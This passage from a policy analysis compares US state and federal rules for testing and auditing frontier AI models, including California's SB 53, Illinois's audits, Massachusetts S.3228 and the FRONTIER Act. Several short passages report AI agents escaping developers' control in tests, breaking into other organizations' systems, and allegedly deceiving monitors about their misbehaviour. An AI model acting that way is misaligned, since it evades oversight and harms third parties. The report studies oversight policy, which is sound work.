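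Reason Foundation worries that quarterly filings, due even when nothing has changed, could become a formality that makes real warnings easy to miss. The concern is fair, but models can change from week to week, so less frequent filings would be a poor remedy. A short standard form would be better, listing each frontier model in internal use, the date of its last full test and any changes since. An official could read it in minutes and would notice a missing test.

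### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a developer must hire an auditor every year. Most of the law takes effect a year before the framework and audit duties, according to Wilson Sonsini. During 2027, Illinois will therefore require developers to summarize assessments made under a framework that it doesn't yet require. This should matter little in practice, since California already requires large developers to have one.

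The text published by the Illinois General Assembly has fairly strong rules on auditor independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety and can see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

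The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. The law entitles state officials only to a redacted version.

This is a compliance audit. It is useful because a skipped test would otherwise be discovered only through a leak or an investigation. But the law does not require the auditor to test the model or to judge whether Tarn's threshold is sensible.

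### Why California dropped its audit

California nearly had a similar rule. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows a deleted clause that would have required annual audits from January 1, 2030. The auditor would have judged whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and would have sent the attorney general a summary. Illinois's audits will start two years earlier than California's would have, and will produce a public report.

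Legislators made the deletion "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly committee's analysis. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in the same round of concessions. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it. A year earlier, Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which also required audits, so the bill's supporters had good reason to compromise.

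*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom convened after that veto, bases its principles on "trust but verify". ARI quotes the report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and its call for independent verification, which cites the tobacco industry's distortion of evidence.

SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, choose their own practices, and has government bodies check what they report. This "trust but verify" approach responds to a dilemma that Ziosi and others describe in their Carnegie report. Legislatures may entrench bad rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

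The final law relies much more on trusting developers than on checking their claims. It requires them to report incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and lets the state sue over false statements, but it doesn't give officials access to models or the power to order tests. The special whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, though Kodama and Chen point out that other employees in California can still report violations under general labor law. Legislators removed contractors from the special protections, which is a weakness because outside firms help run many of the tests. Anthropic's models were in a testing partner's environment when they broke into other organizations' systems.

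### Can disclosure lead to better rules?

ARI mainly objects that a developer may choose weak tests and still comply. It adds that SB 53 doesn't require a developer to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026), describing the law as little more than a duty to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. ARI quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

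Ziosi and others reply that SB 53 is a first step, meant to produce the evidence that legislators need for later rules. They note that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome. One writer is now at Anthropic, another works for California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser is at OpenAI.

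Illinois added an audit requirement about nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, but the idea did not come from California's disclosures. ARI noted in November 2025, before SB 53 had taken effect, that legislators in Illinois and Michigan had already introduced bills requiring audits.

Legislators can still learn from disclosure which tests exist, how much they vary and which companies skip them, but it is less useful for deciding which tests to require. If Tarn reports a virology exam and a rival reports a laboratory trial, nobody can tell from the two summaries which model is more dangerous. Illinois's machine-readable format will make such summaries easier to collect but won't make the results comparable. A common core of tests, run by every large developer alongside its own, would produce much better evidence. A regulator would need the power to update that core, or it would soon go out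 of date, like any benchmark written into a statute.

### Enforcement in the first year

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published commitments that outsiders could compare with its conduct, which counts in favor of disclosure. But the public had no independent finding to settle the dispute.

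California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can still draw on breaches of other statutes, because that law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

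SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for California's suit against OpenAI. Most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, might fit better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". But the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

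The older laws also offer broader remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, while the suit asks for court orders, restitution and the surrender of profits. The suit also seeks small fines of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the court orders would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

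Xinhua reports that the state alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests, but had made only 27 of them public. If that is right, the public did not know about at least 53 incidents, and legislators who relied on published information would have had a badly incomplete record. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of them, because it defines an incident so narrowly.

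OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that a coalition of 15 states is also seeking answers about the breach, though Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law.

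California's complaint mostly concerns how OpenAI ran its tests. It alleges that the company used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. SB 53 sets no conditions for running a test safely. If the state wins, a court could impose such conditions on OpenAI, but they would not bind other developers.

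## What would a fixed testing schedule look like in law?

None of the three US state laws sets a date by which a developer must have its models tested again. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that comes much closer to a fixed schedule. Large frontier developers would have to publish a report on their models' risks at least every 180 days and have outsiders evaluate the models at least every 120 days. The state's House has not agreed to these requirements, and the bill will expire unless both chambers agree on a text by January 5, 2027.

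Senator Rush proposed the schedule in a floor amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Text of amendment (471)* (2026), the day before the Senate passed the bill. The Senate kept the amendment's wording in the bill as passed, S.3228, which is the version now in negotiation.

### A public risk report every 180 days

S.3228 is based on California's law. It has the same thresholds, so it would cover Tarn in full. Developers would have much the same duties to publish a framework, report on each new model and summarize risks from internal use. Unlike under California's law, the framework would also have to cover how the developer assesses its models' ability to automate AI research.

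The developer must also produce the risk report, which covers every frontier model it has released and any internal model whose capabilities "materially exceed" theirs. Tarn could not leave out its strongest model merely by keeping it in-house, although Tarn would be the first to judge whether the difference was material.

For each type of catastrophic risk, the report must summarize what the developer's assessments found and what has changed since the last report. It must also describe the main threat models and how much risk remains after safeguards. Each new report compares the level of risk with the level in the previous one.

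Under S.3228, the developer must give enough evidence for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion" about the risk. This is a much better standard than a ban on misleading statements, because Tarn would need to disclose that its virology score counted refusals as wrong answers even if it sincerely believed in that scoring method.

However, the bill does not expressly require new tests for each edition. Tarn could cite its January results again in July and report no material change. A reader could not check that claim without access to the model.

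### What the outside evaluator must do

An independent evaluator would have that access. At least one outside organization must assess the developer's frontier models for each category of catastrophic risk, taking into account capabilities, threat models and safeguards. It must separately assess how far the models can automate AI research.

The evaluator also reviews the developer's latest risk report. It has to judge whether the report is complete, its methods rigorous and its redactions appropriate, and record any disagreement with the report's claims. The published evaluation must describe its methods and the information behind it, list the people involved, and be signed by the lead evaluator.

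The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted documents and its most capable models, and give reasonable answers to relevant questions. But S.3228 does not expressly require the evaluator to run any tests. It also sets no minimum time with the model and does not mention fine-tuning or elicitation, so an evaluator could read Tarn's files, try the model for an afternoon and write an assessment. If the evaluator argued that a version without refusals was reasonably necessary, Tarn could disagree. A sentence in the bill requiring access to a version with its safeguards off would prevent many such disputes.

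The developer may also impose "reasonable security protocols", which can include limits on taking notes and removing materials. Illinois allows similar limits for its auditors. These limits are easier to defend for someone reading company documents than for someone running an experiment, because an evaluator who cannot record a model's answers cannot show later how they reached their conclusion.

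S.3228 refers to each "category" and each "type" of catastrophic risk but defines neither word, so it is unclear how many categories there are. The definition of catastrophic risk puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one clause, so Tarn could treat them as a single category and test mostly for biology. Such testing could miss a result like the one in the Amazon study, where the model exceeded the main threshold only for radiological plans.

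### Independence, payment and publication

The evaluator must have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer and must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. Before taking the job, the evaluator must certify its independence in writing to the developer and the attorney general, and list its funding and its recent work for the developer.

The developer may still pay the evaluator at market rates if the state has not set up another source of funding and the payment does not depend on the results. These rules are in tension. If a small firm earned 70 percent of its income from evaluating Tarn, it would seem to depend on Tarn financially, yet S.3228 does not limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client. It also lets Tarn choose its evaluator and replace it after a critical report. Other industries have long faced the question of whether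 paid auditors can stay honest under such conditions.

The evaluator must publish its report within 30 days of delivering it to the developer, which must then post a link. The developer therefore does not decide whether the report is published. Redactions are allowed only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that redacts something must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

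The evaluator can challenge redactions in the developer's risk report, which is a real check. It is less clear who controls redactions in the evaluator's own report, because the evaluator publishes it but the redaction clause gives the developer the power to redact. The bill also doesn't require anyone to send the full evaluation to a state official. If the evaluator found a detailed route to a nerve agent and properly kept it out of the public version, the attorney general would have no automatic right to read it. Sending a confidential copy to a qualified official would fix this.

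### The annual audit

S.3228 would also require a yearly compliance audit, separate from these evaluations and much like the one Illinois will require from 2028. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and send that copy to the attorney general.

The evaluator covers the risk report, and the auditor does not review it. The auditor also does not have to check whether the evaluations took place on time, because its job is limited to a different section of the bill. This is a small problem as long as the reports are public and dated, since a journalist could use the dates to find a missed deadline.

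### How many evaluations a year?

S.3228 requires a developer to engage an evaluator "not more than 30 days after publishing each risk report", so the testing schedule depends on how often the developer publishes. The developer must also conduct an evaluation at least once every 120 days, regardless of when it publishes.

Suppose Tarn publishes reports on day 0 and day 180, and starts each evaluation on the last permitted day. The first evaluation starts on day 30. The evaluation for the second report cannot start before day 180, 150 days later, so Tarn needs another evaluation in between. The same thing happens after every report. If Tarn published every 120 days instead, one evaluation after each report would be enough.

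| Day | Reports every 180 days | Reports every 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report | Report |
| 30 | Evaluation | Evaluation |
| 120 | | Report |
| 150 | Evaluation | Evaluation |
| 180 | Report | |
| 210 | Evaluation | |
| 240 | | Report |
| 270 | | Evaluation |
| 330 | Evaluation | |
| Total before day 360 | 2 reports, 4 evaluations | 3 reports, 3 evaluations |

Tarn would produce or pay for six documents on either schedule. If an evaluation costs more than a report, Tarn would save money by reporting more often. The public would also gain from the 120-day schedule, because every evaluator would start with a report no more than 30 days old. On the 180-day schedule, the evaluator who starts on day 150 has to review a five-month-old report that another evaluator may already have examined.

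This count assumes that each report needs a new evaluation, but the wording allows other readings. Tarn might sign a three-year contract with one evaluator and argue that it had engaged someone before every deadline. Only the 120-day limit would then matter, and Tarn could publish two reports a year with three evaluations. The 30-day limit might also apply to conducting the evaluation rather than engaging the evaluator. The evaluator would then have a month to assess every category of risk, which is less time than the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial spent in the laboratory.

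"Once every 120 days" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means that no more than 120 days may pass between evaluations. But a developer could divide the calendar into 120-day blocks and conduct one evaluation in each, so that an evaluation on the first day of one block could be followed by one on the last day of the next, 239 days later. Even on the natural reading, the 120 days might run from the start of an evaluation, its completion or its publication. If each evaluation took 60 days and the 120 days ran from completion, Tarn would start one every 180 days.

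The attorney general could settle most of this by regulation, since S.3228 gives that office the power to make rules. It would be simpler for the legislature to require developers to complete each evaluation within 120 days of completing the last one.

### When the duties would start

S.3228 contains conflicting start dates. One clause starts the evaluation duty on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Another delays the whole chapter on frontier AI until July 1, 2027. A developer might argue that nobody can "qualify" under a chapter that is not yet in force, so its 180 days would run from July 1 and the duty would start on December 28.

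The July date makes the most sense. If the act took effect on January 5, 2027, the first risk reports would be due 180 days later, on July 4, and developers would have to engage evaluators by August 3. If the duty started in January, the first 120 days would end on May 1, before the evaluator had a risk report to review.

### Who would do all this work?

If five developers each had four evaluations a year covering three categories of risk, evaluators would have to produce 60 risk assessments annually. Few organizations can do this work now, and those that can may already advise the developers they would evaluate or depend on them for access.

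S.3228 therefore tasks the attorney general with building a supply of evaluators. The office would publish qualification standards, explore a licensing system, and help new organizations with resources and funding. It would also provide or arrange pooled money for evaluators, though any state contribution would depend on a later appropriation. A pool would be the most useful part of the plan because it could make evaluators less reliant on the companies they judge.

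The attorney general could also rate evaluators on their rigor, their record of finding real problems, and feedback from others, including developers. Developers' feedback should carry little weight except on professionalism and security, since a developer like Tarn is unlikely to praise an evaluator who has just exposed problems with its model.

The plan is not due until a year after the act takes effect. On the dates above, each developer would have engaged evaluators twice by then, in August and around December 1, possibly without any official standard for who is qualified. The bill requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but sets no comparable requirement for evaluators before the attorney general acts. The legislature could reasonably require the standards sooner or allow a longer first interval.

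### A missing penalty

The maximum penalties are the same as in New York and Illinois, and the attorney general must sue to recover them. The penalty clause covers failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and a developer breaking its own framework. It does not list failing to hire an evaluator.

A developer that skipped an audit would be penalized because it must publish the audit report itself. The penalty for skipping an evaluation is less certain, because the evaluator publishes the evaluation and the developer only posts a link. If Tarn never hired an evaluator, the state would have to argue that a link to a nonexistent report counts as a missing "document". A court might accept this argument, but enforcing the most important duty in the bill should not depend on it. The bill could fix this with one line that adds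 failure to obtain an evaluation to the list of violations.

### Would evaluations delay useful models?

Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports OpenAI's main objection that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators fear. The underlying concern is sound, because if a model can find flaws in hospital software, defenders would want it before criminals get something similar, and a month's delay could be harmful.

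S.3228 does not require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. As in California, the release report may come out at the same time as the model. Evaluators follow a fixed schedule whether or not a release is coming. The bill does not count giving an evaluator access as deployment, so doing so would not trigger any release duties.

The state also could not stop a release after a bad evaluation or, as Ryan notes, use the findings to halt AI development. If an evaluator concluded that Tarn's model would help a novice build a weapon, Tarn could keep selling it unless doing so broke Tarn's own framework or another law.

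Evaluations could still cause some delay indirectly. Tarn's cyber specialists would have to set up access, answer questions and respond to drafts. If each evaluation took two weeks of their time, four a year would take eight weeks they might otherwise spend preparing new models for release. Tarn might also choose, sometimes wisely, to hold back a model while an evaluation was under way, because a critical public report soon after launch could hurt sales and help someone suing the company.

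OpenAI's argument would be much stronger against a law that required outside approval before release. The weakness of S.3228 is instead that a new model can be on sale for months before the results of an outside evaluation are published. Suppose an evaluation of Tarn's models starts on January 31 and ends on April 1, and Tarn releases a stronger, newly trained model on April 2. The next evaluation need not start until May 31. If it also took 60 days, the public might not see the results until August 29, almost five months after the release. The legislature could shorten this gap without delaying releases by requiring a developer to engage an evaluator within 30 days of releasing a materially stronger model.

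### Car inspections and engines

Ryan quotes Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy and partnerships, who compares the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks that the brake lights and wipers work. Fowler says the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

The comparison is right about the difference in effort, but it makes the evaluations sound more disruptive than they are. A car can't be driven while its engine is in pieces, but Tarn's customers could keep using one copy of a model while an evaluator tested another. The comparison also makes the Illinois audit sound more rigorous than it is. An Illinois auditor mainly uses the developer's own framework, whereas a car inspector checks the brakes against a standard that the owner did not write.

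OpenAI would prefer every state to follow Illinois. In August 2026 it wrote to Massachusetts legislators to propose an annual audit like Illinois's and warned against "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Fragmentation is a fair worry for the future, because if another state chose a 90-day interval and a different list of risks, developers might have to pay for overlapping evaluations that produced no new information. For now, though, S.3228 mostly adds to the other states' laws without contradicting them, so a developer could probably use one audit to meet the requirements of both Illinois and Massachusetts.

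OpenAI later added that it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). S.3228 lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard that the attorney general has approved, but it has no such option for evaluations. Adding one would be a sensible concession to OpenAI, as long as the federal evaluations were at least as thorough and frequent as those the bill requires.

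Google also opposes the provision. According to Shopifreaks's summary of a report by the technology news site The Information, its reason is that the lack of testing standards leaves both results and compliance uncertain. This is a stronger objection than delay. Two competent evaluators could use different tests and reach different verdicts on the same model, and the attorney general's standards would cover evaluators' qualifications but not their choice of tests. But S.3228 does not require a developer to pass any test, so a disputed result would be embarrassing rather than illegal, and other specialists could use the published methods to judge which evaluator was right. Agreed standards could also take a long time to emerge if nobody has to run the tests from which they usually develop.

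### The supporters

Ryan reports that Anthropic, the best-known supporter, called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project also support it, and PYMNTS reports that Secure AI Project sent a letter to the legislators negotiating the final text.

Anthropic has argued that outsiders should check AI companies' claims. Moberg (2026), in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, describes a September event that Anthropic sponsored. Brian Peters, the company's head of North America government affairs, said there that "AI companies should not be grading their own homework" and that the government "needs to have the power to step in". S.3228 does not provide that power, so Peters was arguing for a stronger law than the one Anthropic had endorsed.

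Anthropic may also find S.3228 easier to comply with than OpenAI would, because Anthropic has already committed in its policy to producing risk reports about as often as the bill would require. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want the rule, but doesn't make its argument wrong.

Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, agrees with OpenAI that regulation should ideally be federal. At the same event, he argued that states are acting because the federal government is not, and that they will continue until a federal law is in place. He and OpenAI therefore disagree mostly about what Massachusetts should do in the meantime.

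### Where the bill stands

The evaluation requirement is a small part of a large bill. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026) describes a $575 million economic development package with 365 policy sections, 105 more than the House version. The Senate passed it just after midnight on July 24, along with a contested change to a tax rebate law, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Even if legislators agree on the AI provisions, the bill could fail because of disputes over taxes or housing.

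Mendelsohn reports that the House had passed its version by 148 votes to 2 on July 8, with no frontier AI provisions. A proposed amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, would have required developers to publish frameworks and name the corporate officer responsible for them. Governor Maura Healey's original proposal had no such safeguards either, so both the House and the governor would have to accept provisions that neither had included.

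A conference committee of three senators and three representatives has had the bill since July 30. Finegold is a member, which helps the provision's chances. But *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reports that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubted in November that the legislature would finish all 13 bills then in negotiation. On December 3, twelve remained, including this one. The House's budget chief, Representative Aaron Michlewitz, and the Senate's, Michael Rodrigues, both sit on the committee. Michlewitz said that some bills might not be finished, while Rodrigues was optimistic.

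If no final bill reaches Healey by January 5, supporters will have to start again in the session that begins the next day. The committee could compromise by keeping the annual audit and deleting the evaluations, which are in a separate subsection. That would bring Massachusetts close to the Illinois model that OpenAI prefers. Developers would still publish a risk report every 180 days, but no outsider would have to check it unless the committee also widened the audit.

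## What has the US federal government done and proposed?

Senator Finegold and OpenAI disagree about the Massachusetts bill, but both would prefer federal regulation. No federal law yet requires AI developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. From October 2023 to January 2025, a presidential order required developers of the largest models to report the results of safety tests. Since then the federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. Bills in Congress would create binding duties, but the most detailed of them would also stop states from imposing stronger ones.

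### Mandatory reports, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) had to report "on an ongoing basis" on its training plans, its protection of the weights, and the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23 FLOP. State legislators later used the 10^26 threshold but not the lower one for biological models.

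The order made reporting compulsory but did not require any particular test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, a company had to describe whatever relevant tests it had run. Tarn could have complied by reporting its 200-question virology exam. Willfully withholding information under the Defense Production Act can bring a fine of at most $10,000, which is small for a company of Tarn's size, and up to a year in prison.

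In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report each quarter on any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, including questions about red-team results. They would not necessarily have had to run new tests each quarter, so a company could have reported the same January result in April and July. But the government would have learned about large training runs before they began, which none of the three state laws requires.

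President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finalized its proposal. The reporting requirement had lasted less than 15 months. Any later president could cancel a new order just as quickly, which is a good reason to put a testing mandate in a statute.

### Voluntary testing by CAISI

CAISI's testing began under Biden, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It now has agreements with five companies, according to CSIS. Its staff test the models themselves, so they can find dangers that a company's own tests missed. However, the agreements don't set a fixed interval for retesting, and a company that withheld a model would face no penalty.

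CAISI has no statute of its own either. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI's appropriation is $15 million, while Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed $100 million a year, according to a fact sheet from Trahan's office (2026). With its current funding, CAISI would struggle to run large trials with human participants for every major release by five companies.

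Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, expanded the voluntary approach. It calls for classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities and invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model. It does not create a mandatory license. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Obernolte and Trahan, Bloomberg Government, 2026) called the order an important step but noted that many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

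Classified benchmarks keep developers from seeing the questions and training their models on them. They also let testers use knowledge of military or intelligence systems that a university could not have. But outside scientists can't check whether the questions are any good. And if CAISI told Tarn only that its model had scored 62 percent, Tarn would have little idea what to fix.

Thirty days is enough time to run many attacks on a simulated network, but not to run an eight-week laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. The order is also voluntary and says "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer three days without breaking any rule. Early access ends when the model is released, so the order does little about a model that becomes more dangerous afterward.

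The accord that six companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary, so a company that fails to hire the outside auditor it promised would face no legal penalty. If the auditors examine only internal controls, they could finish without finding out whether a model released in January had become more dangerous by June.

### Bills that would make the government the tester

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the most direct testing mandate. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, set up a testing program within 90 days. Developers of models above a computation threshold could not release them without taking part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation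 Act of 2025* (2025).

The program is meant to show what a permanent law should contain. The department would have to send Congress a plan based on its test results. According to the text on Congress.wiki, that plan must cover weaponization, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and automated AI development, and recommend standards, certification and licensing rules. This order is sensible because the government would gain experience of testing before deciding which results should block a release. But the bill is stronger on testing before release than afterward, and it has no equivalent of the 120-day limit in Massachusetts.

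Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, introduced a different version in July 2026. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reported that it would make government testing mandatory for the most advanced models but keep the reporting of safety incidents voluntary. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before release. Those that didn't would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

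With a model's weights, the NSA could remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on hacking data and run it as often as the agency's computers allowed. But foreign intelligence services would then have another copy of the weights to try to steal, so the NSA would need to protect its copy at least as well as the developer does.

The bill also defines the models it covers by what they can do. The text published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) covers any model, or system of several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health. That would include Wren's cheap hacking model and, because of the words "could be modified", an open model whose refusals someone like Odell can remove. But Wren would need test results to know that the law applied, and a careless developer could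 honestly say it didn't know.

Warner has since proposed a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board, which would get access to models 45 days before release. That is more than twice the NSA's 21 days, but 11 days shorter than the eight-week laboratory trial. Cyber tests would benefit most from the extra time, because testers could run a first round, fix a broken tool or weak prompt, and still have time for a second.

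Tarn takes in about $1.9 million a day. The minimum fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cost it just over half of that, and the minimum in Warner's July bill would cost it about 5 percent. Tarn might accept the smaller fine to release a model three weeks early. Courts could impose larger fines under either bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. The bill relies on private organizations that a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would license and supervise. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin cited that week's news of a model breaking out of its developer's testing environment.

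Large developers would have duties much like those in Illinois, including the annual compliance audit. But the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for their frameworks by regulation and review them every year. Those requirements could rule out a test as weak as Tarn's virology exam without Congress having to write a better test into the statute.

The bill would also require very large developers to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would report at least every six months on both released models and those in internal use, and could report more often if it thought the risks were changing quickly. This is a good way to set the schedule because the developer can't delay a report by arguing that nothing significant has changed.

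Between reports, the verifier would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that new information or a new capability had made an earlier favorable finding invalid. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings or respond to a significant change in risk, such as one caused by a safety incident or a major update. No state law gives an official that power. It would be useful when someone outside the company publishes a better hacking tool, since the developer may not want to find out how well its model uses the tool.

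The verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would carry out the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had opted in, could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they thought too broad. The bill doesn't say that the developer must restore the text if the Under Secretary agrees, which looks like an oversight.

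| Proposal | Who does the checking | What they check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The model | Before release |
| Warner's July bill | NSA | The model | From at least 21 days before release |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Government | The model | From 45 days before release |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Private auditor | Whether the developer followed its framework | Every year |
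| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Licensed verifier, as well as the auditor | Whether the developer's risk management is adequate | At least every 6 months, and on demand |
| Massachusetts S.3228 | Outside evaluator | The models' risks and the developer's risk report | At least every 120 days |

Two other federal proposals are less developed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the SAFE AI Act as an outline on November 19. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, which could mean an auditor or a tester. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the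 Commerce Committee, has also published a framework. A draft bill from Anthropic and a Senate draft based on a duty of care mainly cover what a developer must do once it knows of a danger.

### Assessing a company or testing its model

The bill published by the US House of Representatives defines an assessment as a review of whether a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation are adequate. The definition does not require the verifier to run the model.

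Suppose Tarn had grown into a very large developer and still used its virology exam. The annual auditor would confirm that Tarn gave the exam. The verifier could also call the exam inadequate, recommend a trial with novices and later judge Tarn's plan for running one. But Tarn would run the trial, and the verifier would not have to test the model. CAISI could test the model itself by trying to get dangerous instructions out of it.

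Model testing and risk management reviews cannot replace each other. A tester who finds no dangerous capability in March learns nothing about whether Tarn's engineers will notice one in April. A verifier may learn a good deal about that by examining Tarn's monitoring, its staffing and its habit of ignoring warnings. A review also covers dangers that exist only in the company's own operations, such as agents with too much access to its computers.

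Several parts of the bill would encourage verifiers to test models anyway. License applicants must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they would use. Developers must give the verifier access to systems as well as documents, and the verifier must report any material limits on that access. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it assessed turn out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. A prudent verifier would therefore want to test a model before approving the developer's account of it.

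The bill weakens that incentive by protecting verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few organizations would take the work if missing one dangerous capability could bankrupt them. But a verifier that carelessly skipped testing would risk only its license. The Under Secretary could close this gap by including direct tests in the minimum requirements for every assessment, though it would be safer for Congress to write that requirement into the definition.

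The standard that verifiers apply is also hard to use. A developer's mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. If a second verifier put the chance at 3 percent, the expected loss would be $15 billion and the model would fail. No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

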